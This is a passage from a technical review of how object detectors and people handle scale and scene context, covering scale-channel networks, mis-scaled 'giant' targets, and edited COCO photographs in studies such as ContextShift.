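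The second design has scale channels but is no better than the ordinary network. It combines the channels in a fully connected layer, which learns a separate weight for each one. Suppose the layer in the invented example has learned a weight of 1 for the full-size copy, −0.5 for the half-size copy and 0 for the rest. The original digit scores 4.0 − 0.3 = 3.7, so training does little to correct the negative weight. The larger digit gets its high score in the half-size copy, so its total is 0.5 − 2.0 = −1.5.

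Adding channels made this design worse because training at one size could not set the extra weights properly. Accuracy at size 4 fell from 39.8 per cent with three channels over a narrower range of sizes to 17.5 per cent with five channels over the full range. When the training digits covered sizes 1 to 4, the five-channel version scored above 99 per cent at every size in that range. The design can therefore learn to combine the channels correctly, but it needs examples of each size.

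In the sliding-window design, the base network scans the whole of every resized copy of the image and keeps the highest score from any position. OverFeat, an early detector, searched images in a similar way. Windows in an enlarged copy contain fragments of the digit, and part of an 8 can look like a 3. Such fragments appear at some sizes and not at others, so the highest score may come from a misleading view. The comparison is not fully controlled, because Jansson and Lindeberg trained this network without batch normalization, a standard step that keeps features in a stable range, after finding that it made the results worse.

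The foveated design, named after the fovea, the area of sharpest vision in the eye, gives each channel a window of the same size at the centre of its copy of the picture. The window covers only the middle of the picture in fine detail if the copy is enlarged, and much more of it in coarser detail if the copy is shrunken. A digit of any size then fits the window of some channel, and the base network never has to process a stray fragment from elsewhere in the picture. Accuracy stays almost level from size ½ to size 4, and falls at size 8 because much of the digit lies outside the picture.

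The channels must be close enough together. In the version that takes the maximum, widening the step between neighbouring channels from a factor of 1.4 to 2 raised the error rate at size 1.4 from 0.7 to 2.4 per cent. Steps smaller than 1.4 brought almost no benefit.

### From digits to photographs

Jansson and Lindeberg also tested the designs on images that are harder to classify than digits on a blank background. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. They trained the networks on the original photographs and tested them on copies between half and twice that size. At half size, accuracy was about 40 per cent for the ordinary network and above 70 per cent for the foveated ones. At twice the size, the figures were about 30 and 50 per cent.

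The foveated networks are clearly better, but their accuracy is no longer constant across sizes. A photograph of 32 × 32 pixels contains little detail, and shrinking it removes more. Shrinking also leaves an empty border, which Jansson and Lindeberg filled by mirroring the image. Enlarging pushes the outer parts of the object out of the frame. Scale invariance can't recover information that is no longer in the picture, so even a perfectly designed network would lose accuracy here.

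The network that joined its channels in a fully connected layer did better than the ordinary network this time, though not as well as the foveated designs. Jansson and Lindeberg attribute the improvement to the photographs, which already show objects at somewhat different sizes and so provide some of the examples the layer needs.

### Objects away from the centre

Detectors have to find several objects anywhere in an image, whereas these classifiers name one object in the middle. The foveated networks are invariant only to resizing around the centre of the image. Jansson and Lindeberg derived a version for scenes with several objects but did not test it. This version compares the channels at each point of the original image. They also suggested a two-stage detector, in which one module picks out interesting points and a foveated network examines each one.

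Altstidl and colleagues varied the position as well as the size of the object. They tested nine classifier designs on 64 × 64 images of emojis, digits, traffic signs and objects photographed from the air. The objects were between 17 and 64 pixels wide, and in three of the four tests each network trained on only a third of these sizes. None of the designs stayed accurate at sizes far from those it had trained on, and they generally did worse on smaller objects than on larger ones.

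One of the most stable designs was a simple variant of the scale-channel network that averages the features from three copies of the image. Two others apply each filter in many sizes, but they took 60 to 80 times as long to train as the ordinary network, which is one practical reason to use resized training images instead.

Perzanowski and Lindeberg (2026), in *Scale-invariant Gaussian derivative residual networks*, extend the approach to deeper networks. They build filters of several sizes from Gaussian derivatives, which are smooth patterns that respond to structures such as edges. They prove that the resulting network is scale covariant. After training at one size, it generalized well over a factor of 4 in size on STL-10, a harder set of photographs than those used to test their earlier designs. They outline how it could detect several objects in one image, but again do not test this.

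In real scenes, objects also change size independently of one another. In *Local Scale Equivariance with Latent Deep Equilibrium Canonicalizer*, Rahman, Yang and colleagues (2025) added a module to existing networks to estimate how to stretch or shrink different parts of the feature maps. They tested it on ImageNet photographs in which they had resized only the main object. Shrinking the object to 0.7 times its original size reduced the accuracy of Swin, a transformer classifier, from 79.6 to 74.7 per cent. The module raised this only to 75.3 per cent, although some of the drop may come from lost detail that no module could restore.

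Rahman and colleagues also had networks outline two objects of independently varying size in each image, a task closer to detection. The module improved overlap with the correct outlines by about 1.2 points on average over the best alternative method. That alternative also used training images with randomly stretched regions, so the structural change improved on what varied training data could achieve.

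### Covariant filters in a working detector

Some detectors already have part of the structure of a scale-channel network. SNIP applies one detector to three resized copies of an image, but successive sizes differ by a factor of about 1.7, more than the factor of 1.4 that worked well for digits. A feature pyramid is less like a scale-channel network because its levels come from different depths of the backbone, and so from different filters.

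Kumar, Brazil and colleagues (2022), in *DEVIANT*, put scale-covariant filters into the backbone of a detector that already had a feature pyramid. The detector uses a single camera image to draw three-dimensional boxes around cars. A car's size in the image changes with its distance, so covariance should help the detector estimate that distance. Kumar and colleagues used each filter in three sizes, the largest about 1.2 times the smallest, and trained the detector with and without randomly resizing the images. The table gives AP for cars of moderate difficulty in KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes, at a three-dimensional IoU of at least 0.7.

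| Training images | Ordinary filters | Covariant filters |
|---|---|---|
| Without random resizing | 14.15 | 14.77 |
| With random resizing | 15.48 | 16.54 |

Covariant filters helped in both cases, but random resizing helped slightly more, and combining the two worked best. At a looser IoU threshold of 0.5, covariant filters raised AP from 43.99 to 46.00 with random resizing but lowered it from 44.40 to 43.25 without it.

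Covariance may not be the main reason for the gain from 15.48 to 16.54, since a version with the new type of filter in only one size reached 16.29. The new filters are combinations of fixed, smooth patterns, which may be easier to train than freely chosen weights.

The covariant detector also transferred better to the driving scenes of nuScenes, where its average error in estimating distance was 1.26 metres, compared with 1.45 for the ordinary version. But it was slightly less accurate at drawing two-dimensional boxes on KITTI. The benefit therefore seems to be in estimating distance, and the study contains no evidence that covariant filters help a detector find cars it would otherwise miss.

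*Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025) returns to this approach and lists earlier uses of scale-covariant networks in classification, tracking and 3D object classification, but not in ordinary 2D detection. None of these studies trains a detector on everyday objects at one size and tests it at others, which would be a direct test.

### Twenty architectures compared

If the structural explanation accounts for differences between current networks, those whose features change least when an image shrinks should also keep their accuracy best. Kirupakaran (2026) tested this prediction in *Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance*, using 20 ImageNet classifiers from seven families, including convolutional networks and transformers. Kirupakaran shrank the test images step by step and recorded the smallest relative size at which each network kept a set fraction of its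 full-size accuracy. This size is called the characteristic scale, and a lower value means that the network tolerates more shrinking.

A network's accuracy on full-size images predicted its characteristic scale well (*r* = −0.890), but the stability of its features had no measurable relation to that scale (*r* = −0.003). According to the fitted line, a network with 70 per cent accuracy tolerates shrinking images to 0.74 of their original size, and one with 80 per cent accuracy tolerates shrinking them to 0.61. Adding the number of parameters or the network's family to accuracy did not significantly improve the prediction.

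This is evidence against the idea that some current networks perform better on small images because their features are more stable. It is much weaker evidence against the structural explanation as a whole, because the comparison includes no network designed to be scale covariant. Covariance is also different from stability, since a covariant network's features may change considerably with size as long as they change predictably. With only 20 networks, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation runs from −0.53 to 0.48, so a moderate relation in either direction is still possible.

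Shrinking an image also removes detail, so the characteristic scale partly measures how well a network performs with less information. That could be why the more accurate networks did better. Enlarging the objects would test the structural explanation more cleanly, as it did with the digits.

Kirupakaran's remarks about individual networks also need some caution. The paper describes Swin-T as more tolerant of shrinking than its accuracy predicts, but Swin-T's characteristic scale is higher than predicted, which means it is less tolerant by the paper's definition. This misinterpretation does not affect the correlations.

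Altstidl and colleagues found a different pattern when they compared four designs that handle size in different ways. Designs whose features came closer to covariance were generally more accurate at sizes missing from training. But across repeated training runs of the same design, there was no clear relation between covariance and accuracy. Together with the digit experiments, this suggests that a network's structure matters most when it is tested at sizes it was not trained on.

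Most detectors are trained on randomly resized images, so their training data covers a wide range of object sizes. A lack of scale covariance should therefore reduce their accuracy most on sizes outside that range. It may also increase the number of training examples required within the range. When Jansson and Lindeberg reduced the number of training digits while keeping the full range of sizes, the foveated networks remained more accurate than the ordinary network.

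## Objects enlarged while the scene stays the same

One way to test the context explanation is to enlarge a single object and leave the rest of the scene alone. The experiments with scale channels don't test it, because a digit on a blank background has no surroundings to be the wrong size for. In a computer-rendered scene, the enlarged object shows at least as much detail as before, so lost detail can't explain any misses. If people or detectors miss the object more often, either they are not used to seeing it at that size in pixels, or its size looks wrong relative to the rest of the scene.

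In 2017, one group found that people often overlooked giant objects, while three detectors did no worse on them. In 2021, another group found that enlarging objects made both people and a neural network worse at recognizing them. The results for machines conflict less than they seem to, because the two groups gave their networks different tasks and measured different things.

### A giant toothbrush on the sink

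In *Humans, but Not Deep Neural Networks, Often Miss Giant Targets in Scenes*, Eckstein, Koehler and colleagues (2017) asked 60 students to search 42 scenes rendered with a video-game engine. Each scene had its own target, such as a toothbrush, a computer mouse or a parking meter. The students read the target's name, looked freely around the scene for one second, and then rated on a ten-point scale whether the target was there. They knew that half of the images contained the target, but not that some targets would be the wrong size.

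The researchers made five versions of every scene, and each student saw only one of them.

| Version | Target | Rest of the scene | Images per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Usual size | Usual size | 7 |
| Mis-scaled | 3 to 4 times larger | Usual size | 7 |
| Zoomed | As large as in the mis-scaled version | Enlarged to match, then cropped | 7 |
| Normal, no target | Absent | Usual size | 14 |
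| Zoomed, no target | Absent | Enlarged to match, then cropped | 7 |

The students found fewer of the mis-scaled targets than of the normal ones, although the mis-scaled ones were larger and stayed in the same place. In the zoomed version, they found the target almost every time. A toothbrush covers the same area of the screen in the zoomed and mis-scaled versions, but it was hard to find only when the sink beside it was too small to match, so its size on the screen cannot explain the misses.

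The zoomed version is an imperfect control because cropping removes part of the scene, leaving the students less to search and fewer objects to confuse with the target. That may be one reason they did so well. But the normal and mis-scaled versions show the same area, so the larger target should have been easier to find.

Eckstein and colleagues measured the effect with an index of detectability, *d*′, which takes false alarms into account as well as hits:

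*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate).

The function *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1. If students find 84 per cent of the targets and wrongly report a target in 14 per cent of the images without one, *d*′ is 0.99 + 1.08 = 2.07. If they find 71 per cent, *d*′ drops to 0.55 + 1.08 = 1.63. The measured values were similar, at 2.09 for normal targets and 1.68 for mis-scaled ones. Both kinds of image share the same target-free version, and therefore the same false alarm rate, so the whole drop comes from missed targets.

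### Looking without finding

Eckstein and colleagues tracked the students' gaze to test whether a target's strange size had led them to look in the wrong part of the scene. When students missed a target, their closest glance was about as near to it whether the target was mis-scaled or normal. Even when they looked within 2 degrees of the target, the miss rate was 0.24 for mis-scaled targets and 0.12 for normal ones, a difference close to the 0.13 found across all trials. Some of these looks may have been less deliberate, because a giant target is easier to glance at by accident, but the students' gaze evidently reached many of the targets they missed.

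The closest equivalent in a detector occurs when the classifier rejects a candidate box that fits the object. Miller and colleagues found that this was the most common way for detectors to miss an object in COCO, but they did not test whether any of those rejections happened because the object was the wrong size for the scene.

The effect does not arise because the rendered objects were hard to recognize at close range. Eckstein and colleagues showed the enlarged targets on a plain grey background to 105 other people and asked them to name each object. For 30 of the 42 objects, more than 80 per cent gave the correct name. When the researchers repeated the analysis with only those 30, the miss rate was still higher for mis-scaled targets (0.29) than for normal ones (0.16).

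The difference persisted through the first five blocks of seven trials and shrank in the last block. Eckstein and colleagues conclude that people eventually learn to expect odd sizes. The evidence for this is weak, because each student saw only seven mis-scaled targets, about one per block. The result for the last block depends on roughly 70 trials from 60 people.

### Why it may pay to miss giant objects

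Eckstein and colleagues think the brain quickly works out how large the target should be in the scene and gives priority to shapes of about that size. This helps people reject look-alikes when they have to decide fast, so the researchers do not regard the misses as a defect of human vision. The strategy does little harm, since objects like giant toothbrushes are rare outside experiments.

They suggest that expected size may work like a prior probability. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a shape is the target equal the odds based on its size alone, multiplied by how many times better its appearance fits the target than it fits a look-alike. In an invented example, a blurred shape fits a toothbrush four times better than it fits a look-alike.

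| Size of the shape | Odds from size alone | Fit to a toothbrush | Final odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | 1 to 1 | 4 times better | 4 to 1 for a toothbrush |
| Four times too large | 1 to 20 | 4 times better | 5 to 1 against |
| Four times too large, seen sharply | 1 to 20 | 100 times better | 5 to 1 for a toothbrush |

The last row shows why expected size should matter less to an observer who sees the object clearly. Similarly, Eckstein and colleagues expect people to benefit more than detectors from expected size, because human vision is coarse away from the centre of gaze, where neighbouring objects also interfere with one another. But this is hard to reconcile with the eye-tracking results, since the students also missed giant targets near the centre of their gaze. Perhaps a brief look during a one-second search provides too little detail to outweigh the prior.

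The students still found about seven in ten of the mis-scaled targets, so the effect looks more like a prior that other evidence can outweigh than a filter that removes every object of the wrong size. Eckstein made a stronger claim than these results support when he said in an interview with UC Santa Barbara that the brain automatically ignores things at the wrong scale.

To show what happens without such a prior, Eckstein and colleagues ran Faster R-CNN on ten real photographs. In one, the detector gave a probability of 0.5 that a keyboard near a person's hand was a mobile phone, although the keyboard was five times larger than the hand. Sixty more people saw the photographs for one second each, with a red box around the object the detector picked. They rarely accepted the detector's wrong identifications.

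This example does not measure how often detectors make such errors, because the researchers picked the photographs to show the problem and only five contained a look-alike. People may also have rejected the keyboard because they saw its keys, without considering its size. A stricter test would shrink the keyboard to the size of a phone and check whether people began to accept it.

In *Visual Attention*, a commentary on the study, Wolfe (2017) remarks that computer algorithms typically do not use an object's plausible size but perhaps should. Eckstein and colleagues cite an earlier system that used plausible size and produced fewer false alarms. However, the keyboard example concerns false alarms, and a detector that relied on expected size could also start to miss real objects, as the students did.

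### Three detectors and a missing control

Eckstein and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN, YOLO and R-FCN, a two-stage detector similar to Faster R-CNN. All three were trained on COCO, which includes only three of the experiment's 14 kinds of target (toothbrushes, parking meters and computer mice). The researchers could therefore use only 12 of the scenes the students had searched, and they rendered 31 more. Across these 43 scenes, each detector's average probability for the target did not fall when the target was mis-scaled.

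The sample is small, and the hit rate can change while the average probability stays the same. Suppose a detector gives the targets in two normal scenes probabilities of 0.6 each, and gives the enlarged targets 0.95 and 0.25. Both averages are 0.6, but at a confidence threshold of 0.5 the detector finds both normal targets and misses one of the enlarged ones.

The researchers also picked the probabilities in a way that helped the detectors. Of all the candidate regions that overlapped the target, they kept the one with the highest probability for the right class. The chosen region always contained at least half of the target, which is a looser requirement than the usual one. A region that covers half of a toothbrush and an equal area of the sink has an IoU of only 0.33, so it would not normally count as a correct detection.

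A more serious gap is that the researchers compared the detectors only on normal and mis-scaled targets. Detectors usually do better when an object covers more pixels, so enlarging a toothbrush three or four times should help them and could hide a loss from the mismatch with the scene. The invented probabilities below are for two detectors that would look identical without the zoomed version.

| | Normal | Mis-scaled | Zoomed |
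|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Detector B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Neither detector does worse on mis-scaled targets than on normal ones. Detector A performs the same regardless of target size or scene. Detector B gains 0.20 when the whole scene is enlarged, but loses all of that gain when only the target is enlarged. The zoomed version revealed the same kind of loss in the students. For the detectors, the experiment shows only that any harm from the mismatch did not exceed the benefit of the extra pixels.

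This gap would be easy to fill. Eckstein (2017) published the scenes, the students' responses and the detectors' probabilities as *Data from "Humans but not Deep Neural Networks Often Miss Giant Targets in Scenes"*, so anyone could run a detector on the zoomed images. The study used early detectors, and researchers have since enlarged objects in photographs to test detectors from 2026.

### Enlarged objects in a simulated home

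The second experiment is part of *When Pigs Fly* (2021), which presents the Out-of-Context Dataset, a set of rendered images of household objects from 36 classes. In 5,858 of the images, the object is two to four times its normal size. Other images show objects floating in the air, in places where they do not belong, or without any context.

According to *Supplementary Material for When Pigs Fly*, Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used VirtualHome, a simulator with seven apartments. They generally placed the camera 1.5 metres from the object and slightly above it, and moved neither when they enlarged the object. Kreiman Lab filtered the images by hand and kept only those of good quality, according to the code published with its *BigPictureNet*.

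In this experiment, a box marked the object in advance, so it could be named without searching for it. Enlarging the object lowered accuracy both for people and for CRTNet, a neural network the researchers designed.

The students in the 2017 search experiment missed giant targets that they had looked at, and the people in the 2021 experiment did worse on enlarged objects whose position they already knew. Both results suggest that a wrong size makes an object harder for people to recognize, whether or not it also makes the object harder to find.

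CRTNet's design makes context hard to ignore. According to the Kreiman Lab, one part of the network receives only the contents of the box, enlarged or shrunk to 224 × 224 pixels, while another receives the surrounding scene at the same resolution. The network makes one prediction from the object alone, *y*ₜ, and another from the object and its context together, *y*ₜ,꜀. It also estimates its confidence *p* in the first prediction and uses it to weight the two:

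*y* = *p* × *y*ₜ + (1 − *p*) × *y*ₜ,꜀.

In this invented example, an enlarged mug looks like a mug on its own but like a bucket beside the furniture.

| Prediction | Mug | Bucket |
|---|---|---|
| From the object alone | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| From the object and its context | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Combined, with *p* = 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| Combined, with *p* = 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.34 |

The context leads the network to the wrong answer when the network has little confidence in its prediction from the object's appearance. Otherwise, the network uses that prediction. The designers let it answer from appearance alone because a network that always relies on context makes mistakes when the context is unusual.

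### Does context explain CRTNet's errors?

A comparison in *When Pigs Fly* weakens the explanation that CRTNet fails on enlarged objects because it uses context. Across the context conditions, CRTNet's accuracy had a correlation of 0.89 with people's, and so did the accuracy of a version that used only the prediction from the object alone. The network therefore does not need its context branch to be less accurate in the same conditions where people are less accurate.

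The correlation covers floating and misplaced objects as well as enlarged ones, so it does not show what the context branch contributes to the errors on enlarged objects. Part of the correlation may arise because people and networks are both less accurate on small objects. Bomatter and colleagues separate the images by whether the object spans more than 2 degrees of the viewer's field of vision, about 60 pixels on the display they assume. A difference in difficulty between these two groups would raise the correlation even for a network that did not use context.

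Separating the images by size also complicates the comparison. A mug 40 pixels wide belongs to the smaller group, but if the simulator enlarges it to 120 pixels, it presumably moves to the larger group and is compared with objects that are large without being enlarged, such as microwaves. This usefully keeps the size on the screen roughly similar, much as the zoomed version did in the search experiment, but it compares different kinds of object. The dataset has no version in which the whole scene grows with the object.

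Faster R-CNN would be a better link to the earlier study than CRTNet, because it is a detector. But the researchers gave it the box in advance too, so it only had to name the object, not propose where it was. The correlation between its accuracy and people's was 0.73, clearly lower than CRTNet's. Bomatter and colleagues present its accuracy in each condition only as a bar chart without printed values. The correlation alone doesn't show whether Faster R-CNN lost accuracy on enlarged objects, since it could be high or low either way.

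### Context matters most for small objects

*When Pigs Fly* also tests networks on Cut-and-paste, an earlier dataset of edited COCO photographs that shows objects in four conditions. In the first, the object remains in its original photograph. In the "minimal context" condition, grey pixels replace everything outside the object's box. For the other two, the editors cut out the object and paste it into another photograph. This photograph contains an object of the same class in the "congruent" condition and comes from an image of a different class in the "incongruent" condition.

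Congruent and incongruent images both contain pasted objects, so both can show traces of editing. A difference in accuracy between them is therefore better evidence that context affects detection than a difference between pasted and untouched objects.

The dataset has four ranges of object size. The last column gives the share of a 1,280 × 1,024 display that a square object in the middle of each range would cover.

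| Visual angle | Size in pixels | Share of the display |
|---|---|---|
| 1 degree | 16 to 32 | 0.04% |
| 2 degrees | 56 to 72 | 0.3% |
| 4 degrees | 112 to 144 | 1.3% |
| 8 degrees | 224 to 288 | 5% |

Context matters most for the smallest objects. Bomatter and colleagues attribute this to the ratio between the object and its context, and Jamali and colleagues expected the same pattern in detectors. An object 256 pixels wide has over 100 times the area of one 24 pixels wide and can usually be recognized without context.

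Enlarging an object makes its size wrong for the scene, but it also makes the scene less important for recognizing the object. An object 30 pixels wide becomes 120 pixels wide when enlarged four times, which moves it from the range where context matters most to one where context matters much less. A network that relies heavily on context for small objects could therefore still detect enlarged ones, so finding no effect on enlarged objects does not rule out an effect on shrunken ones.

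### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The table compares the two experiments.

| | Search experiment (2017) | Simulated home (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Enlargement | 3 to 4 times | 2 to 4 times |
| People's task | Decide whether a named object is present | Name an object in a marked box |
| Main networks | Three ordinary detectors | CRTNet, built to use context |
| Training images | COCO | COCO-Stuff |
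| Score for networks | Average probability of the right class | Share of objects named correctly |
| Version with the whole scene enlarged | For people only | None |

The most visible difference is that only one study provided the box in advance, but this probably explains little. The box should make the task easier, yet the loss appeared in the study that provided it. Eckstein and colleagues also used the target's known position, since they looked only at regions that overlapped it. Their detectors still had to propose such a region, but neither study counted how often a network failed to find an object unaided.

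Differences in the training images are also a weak explanation. COCO-Stuff consists of COCO photographs with added labels for backgrounds such as walls and grass, so the networks in both studies learned from much the same pictures. Both groups tested their networks on scenes rendered with the Unity engine.

The way the networks handle size may matter more. In an ordinary detector, an enlarged toothbrush covers more cells of the feature map, which usually helps. CRTNet resizes the contents of every box to 224 × 224 pixels, so an enlarged object is sharper but doesn't cover more cells. The benefit of a larger object could therefore have hidden a loss from context in the 2017 study, and would have hidden less of it in the 2021 study. Neither group tested this directly.

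Acharya, Roy and colleagues (2022) provide better evidence on whether a network's use of context matters. In *Detecting out-of-context objects using contextual cues*, they edited COCO photographs to make 106,036 images with an object that does not fit. In 33,899 of them, the object is two to five times too large, and in the rest it is in the wrong kind of scene, such as an elephant indoors. They then trained an object-naming network both with and without a component called a context graph, which learns how the classes, positions and sizes of neighbouring objects predict an object's class.

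| | Objects that fit the scene | Objects that do not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Without the context graph | 77% | 69% |
| With the context graph | 98% | 30% |

The context graph raised accuracy by 21 points on ordinary objects and lowered it by 39 points on objects that did not fit. Acharya and colleagues intended the drop, because their system flags an object as out of place when the network's answer disagrees with that of a classifier that examines only the object.

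The result shows that two versions of a network can respond very differently to an unusual context, depending on how strongly their design ties an object's label to its neighbours. This makes the difference between CRTNet and the three detectors less surprising. But two thirds of the edited images contain objects in the wrong scene, and the table does not separate these images from those with enlarged objects. Even without the context graph, the network shares some information between neighbouring objects, which may be one reason it still did 8 points worse on objects that did not fit their context.

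Size seems to be a somewhat weaker cue than the kind of scene. Acharya and colleagues scored the system by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen unusual object as more unusual than a randomly chosen ordinary one, where guessing would score 0.5. The system scored 0.986 for objects in the wrong scene and 0.921 for enlarged objects. They attribute the lower score to the loss of depth in a photograph, since a large box may contain a giant object or just a near one. For example, the system missed a slightly enlarged laptop and an enlarged backpack.

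Acharya and colleagues also tried flagging objects that a classifier identified with low confidence. On the edited photographs, this scored 0.043. A score so far below 0.5 means that the classifier was usually more confident about the unusual objects than about the ordinary ones. A network that classifies objects mainly by their own appearance would probably do this if many of the unusual objects were large and clearly visible. The result resembles the behaviour of the three detectors in 2017, although the paper does not make this comparison.

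Detectors may learn little from ordinary training about how large an object should be relative to its neighbours. *Machine vision benefits from human contextual expectations* argues that people and machines learn about context from different experiences. People often see the same street with and without a car, so they can learn what to expect on the street separately from what cars look like. Networks mostly learn from photographs that contain both, and may learn little from the street if the car provides much more information. The same could apply to size, since objects in photographs nearly always have a plausible size and a detector rarely needs to check it.

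### The effect of rendered scenes

Textures and lighting in a simulated home differ from those in photographs, and this affects how well networks trained on photographs use context. Acharya and colleagues gave their system the true boxes and class names, and its score for flagging unusual objects still fell from 0.980 on their edited photographs to 0.709 on the simulated images of the Out-of-Context Dataset. With predicted class names, it fell from 0.897 to 0.587, not far above guessing. They note that object sizes and combinations may also differ between COCO and the simulated rooms. The simulated images also include floating objects, which the edited photographs do not, so the drop is not entirely due to rendering.

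Bomatter and colleagues tried to remove this difference by training CRTNet on rendered images of five apartments. The network then named 80 per cent of objects correctly in their normal test images, compared with 88 per cent in images of two apartments kept out of training. This shows that it can adapt to rendered scenes. They describe the test only for objects in normal contexts, so it does not show whether the adapted network would still lose accuracy on enlarged objects.

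Those training images would be well suited to finding out. Their camera distances range from 0.5 to 5 metres, and an object's width in the image is inversely proportional to its distance. A mug seen from 0.5 metres is about as wide in the image as a mug three times too large seen from 1.5 metres. Training on these images would expose a detector to mugs at that pixel size, with the table and cupboards enlarged to match. If the detector found the mug from 0.5 metres but missed the giant one from 1.5 metres, neither lost detail nor an unfamiliar pixel size could easily explain the miss.

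## Objects shrunk, moved and pasted into other scenes

Rendered scenes look different from the photographs that detectors learn from, and editing real photographs avoids this problem. Researchers cut an object out of a photograph and resize it, move it or paste it into another scene, so the object keeps its real texture and shape. But cutting and pasting leave traces, and a detector may react to those rather than to the change in size, position or scene.

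### An elephant in the living room

For *The Elephant in the Room* (2018), Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos pasted an elephant from one COCO photograph into a picture of a living room and moved it step by step across the scene. A strong version of Faster R-CNN detected the elephant at some positions, missed it at others and labelled it a chair at one. The elephant also changed how the model detected other objects, including some it did not overlap. The model stopped detecting a cup and a book, and it relabelled a chair as a couch.

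Rosenfeld and colleagues found similar errors when they chose photographs and objects at random and tried four other detectors. The errors also occurred without an unfamiliar combination of classes. When they copied a cow to another place in the same photograph, a detector labelled the copy's foot, which was near a television, as a remote control.

To estimate how often a pasted object disturbs the others, they moved one across each of 29 photographs in steps of 5 pixels. At every position, they paired the detector's boxes with boxes of the same class from the unedited photograph and calculated

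*S* = (sum of the IoUs of all pairs) / max(*n* − 1, *n*₀),

where *n*₀ and *n* are the numbers of boxes before and after the edit. Subtracting 1 leaves out the pasted object itself. Suppose the detector finds four objects in the original. After the edit, two boxes are unchanged, one overlaps its old position by 0.8, and the fourth is gone. The score is 2.8 / 4 = 0.7. A position counts as affected if its score is below a threshold, so at 0.5 this one would not count, although the detector lost an object.

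| Positions included | Affected at 0.5 | Affected at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20.6% | 75.6% |
| Pasted object covers at most 20% of any other object | 6.7% | 51.3% |
| Pasted object covers no other object | 4.5% | 22.4% |

Most of the larger disturbances therefore occurred when the pasted object hid part of another one, and partly hidden objects are harder to detect in any photograph. The remaining 4.5 per cent is harder to explain. These figures cover only the other objects in the scene. Rosenfeld and colleagues do not report how often the detectors missed the pasted object, which would be better evidence about the effect of an unusual context.

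They suggest several causes besides one object hiding another. Small shifts can change the output of a network that shrinks its feature maps in stages. Non-maximum suppression can spread a change from one detection to others, because a box that disappears no longer suppresses its neighbours. The network may also have learned which objects usually appear together. They mainly suspect what they call feature interference, in which the features for one object also contain information from the pixels around it.

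They tested this on a partly hidden cat that the detector YOLOv3 labelled a zebra. Blacking out everything outside the bounding box did not change the label. Blacking out the rest of the box as well, so that only the cat remained, changed it to "cat". Random noise outside the box then changed it to "dog". Pixels both inside and outside the box can evidently affect the label, although this is a single example.

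### The problem of pasted edges

A cut-out object has abrupt edges that rarely occur in photographs, and Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that these may contribute to the errors. There is good evidence that detectors trained on such edges respond to them. In *Cut, Paste and Learn*, Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert (2017) trained Faster R-CNN on grocery products pasted into indoor scenes and tested it on images of real kitchens. The mAP was 65.9 with hard edges in the training images, and 73.7 when the training set included several copies of each scene that differed only in how the edges were blended. Dwibedi and colleagues conclude that the first detector had learned to detect the edges instead of the products.

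Smoother edges do not always improve detection. Dwibedi and colleagues got an mAP of only 58.4 when their training images used Poisson blending alone, a common technique for hiding seams. A detector trained on ordinary photographs has had no chance to learn that a hard edge marks an object, but pasted edges could still disturb its features, so a fair test should compare several kinds of blending.

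In *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context* (2025), Yang, Jordan and colleagues used an image generator to replace one object in each COCO photograph with an object of a randomly chosen class. The new object had to fit the old one's space, so it was often the wrong size for the scene. In 1,000 images that people had checked, four detectors found between 39 and 68 per cent of the successfully generated objects.

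Those rates are low, but some of the objects may be badly drawn, and there are no comparable figures for the original objects. The finished dataset of 97,722 images is also unsuitable for counting misses, because Yang and colleagues kept an image only if the detector YOLOv8x found the new object in it.

### One edited object per photograph

The most extensive test of this kind uses COCO's validation photographs. In *ContextShift* (2026), Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar shrank, enlarged, rotated or moved one object per photograph and left the other objects unchanged. A network trained to remove objects from pictures filled the gap with plausible background. They made the edits at several strengths, and some edits required free space around the object.

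| Edit | Strengths | Objects that qualify | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking | 10 to 75% | Any | 4,952 |
| Enlarging | 10 to 75% | Under half of the image, with room to grow | 1,376 |
| Rotating | 45, 90, 180 and 270 degrees | Under a quarter of the image, with room to turn | 1,582 |
| Moving | 5 to 40% of the image's size | Enough free space in one direction | 1,355 |

They tested five detectors, including D-FINE, a recent variant of DETR. The next table shows how much the number of misses changed for the edited objects, averaged over all strengths, at a confidence threshold of 0.25.

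| Edit | Deformable DETR | D-FINE | Faster R-CNN | RF-DETR | YOLO26 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking | +41.4% | +79.0% | +168.1% | +123.0% | +119.2% | +106.2% |
| Enlarging | −5.4% | −12.3% | −7.1% | −7.9% | −9.6% | −8.5% |
| Rotating | +61.9% | +87.1% | +147.0% | +84.3% | +86.9% | +93.5% |
| Moving | +8.9% | +20.7% | +40.7% | +12.0% | −0.2% | +16.4% |

(The summary in the main text gives the last mean a minus sign, but the results for the five detectors show that it should be positive.)

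These percentages are relative to each detector's misses before the edit. A rise of 106 per cent takes a detector that first missed 10 of 100 objects to about 21 misses, and one that first missed 30 to about 62. The detectors differ less in AP. After shrinking, all five kept 77 to 83 per cent of their original AP on the edited objects.

Moving an object involves the same cutting, filling and pasting as shrinking it but keeps its size and appearance the same, so it is a rough check on the effect of editing traces. Misses rose only slightly when objects were moved, which suggests that these traces explain little of the effect of shrinking. However, the check covered only objects with free space around them.

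Rotation raised misses almost as much as shrinking did and lowered AP far more, to 57 per cent of its original value. Zlotnikov and colleagues treat rotation as a change of context because the object no longer lines up with the scene. But an upside-down dog would also look unusual on a blank background, and detectors rarely see one in training, so the extra misses need not come from the context. The result still shows that an edit can cause many misses without changing the object's size.

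An edit can also affect unedited objects. Faster R-CNN missed 7.1 per cent fewer of the enlarged objects, but its misses over all objects in those photographs rose by 2.7 per cent. It must therefore have missed more of the other objects, even though the enlarged ones did not overlap them. This resembles the disturbances around the pasted elephant.

### Lost detail or a poor fit with the scene

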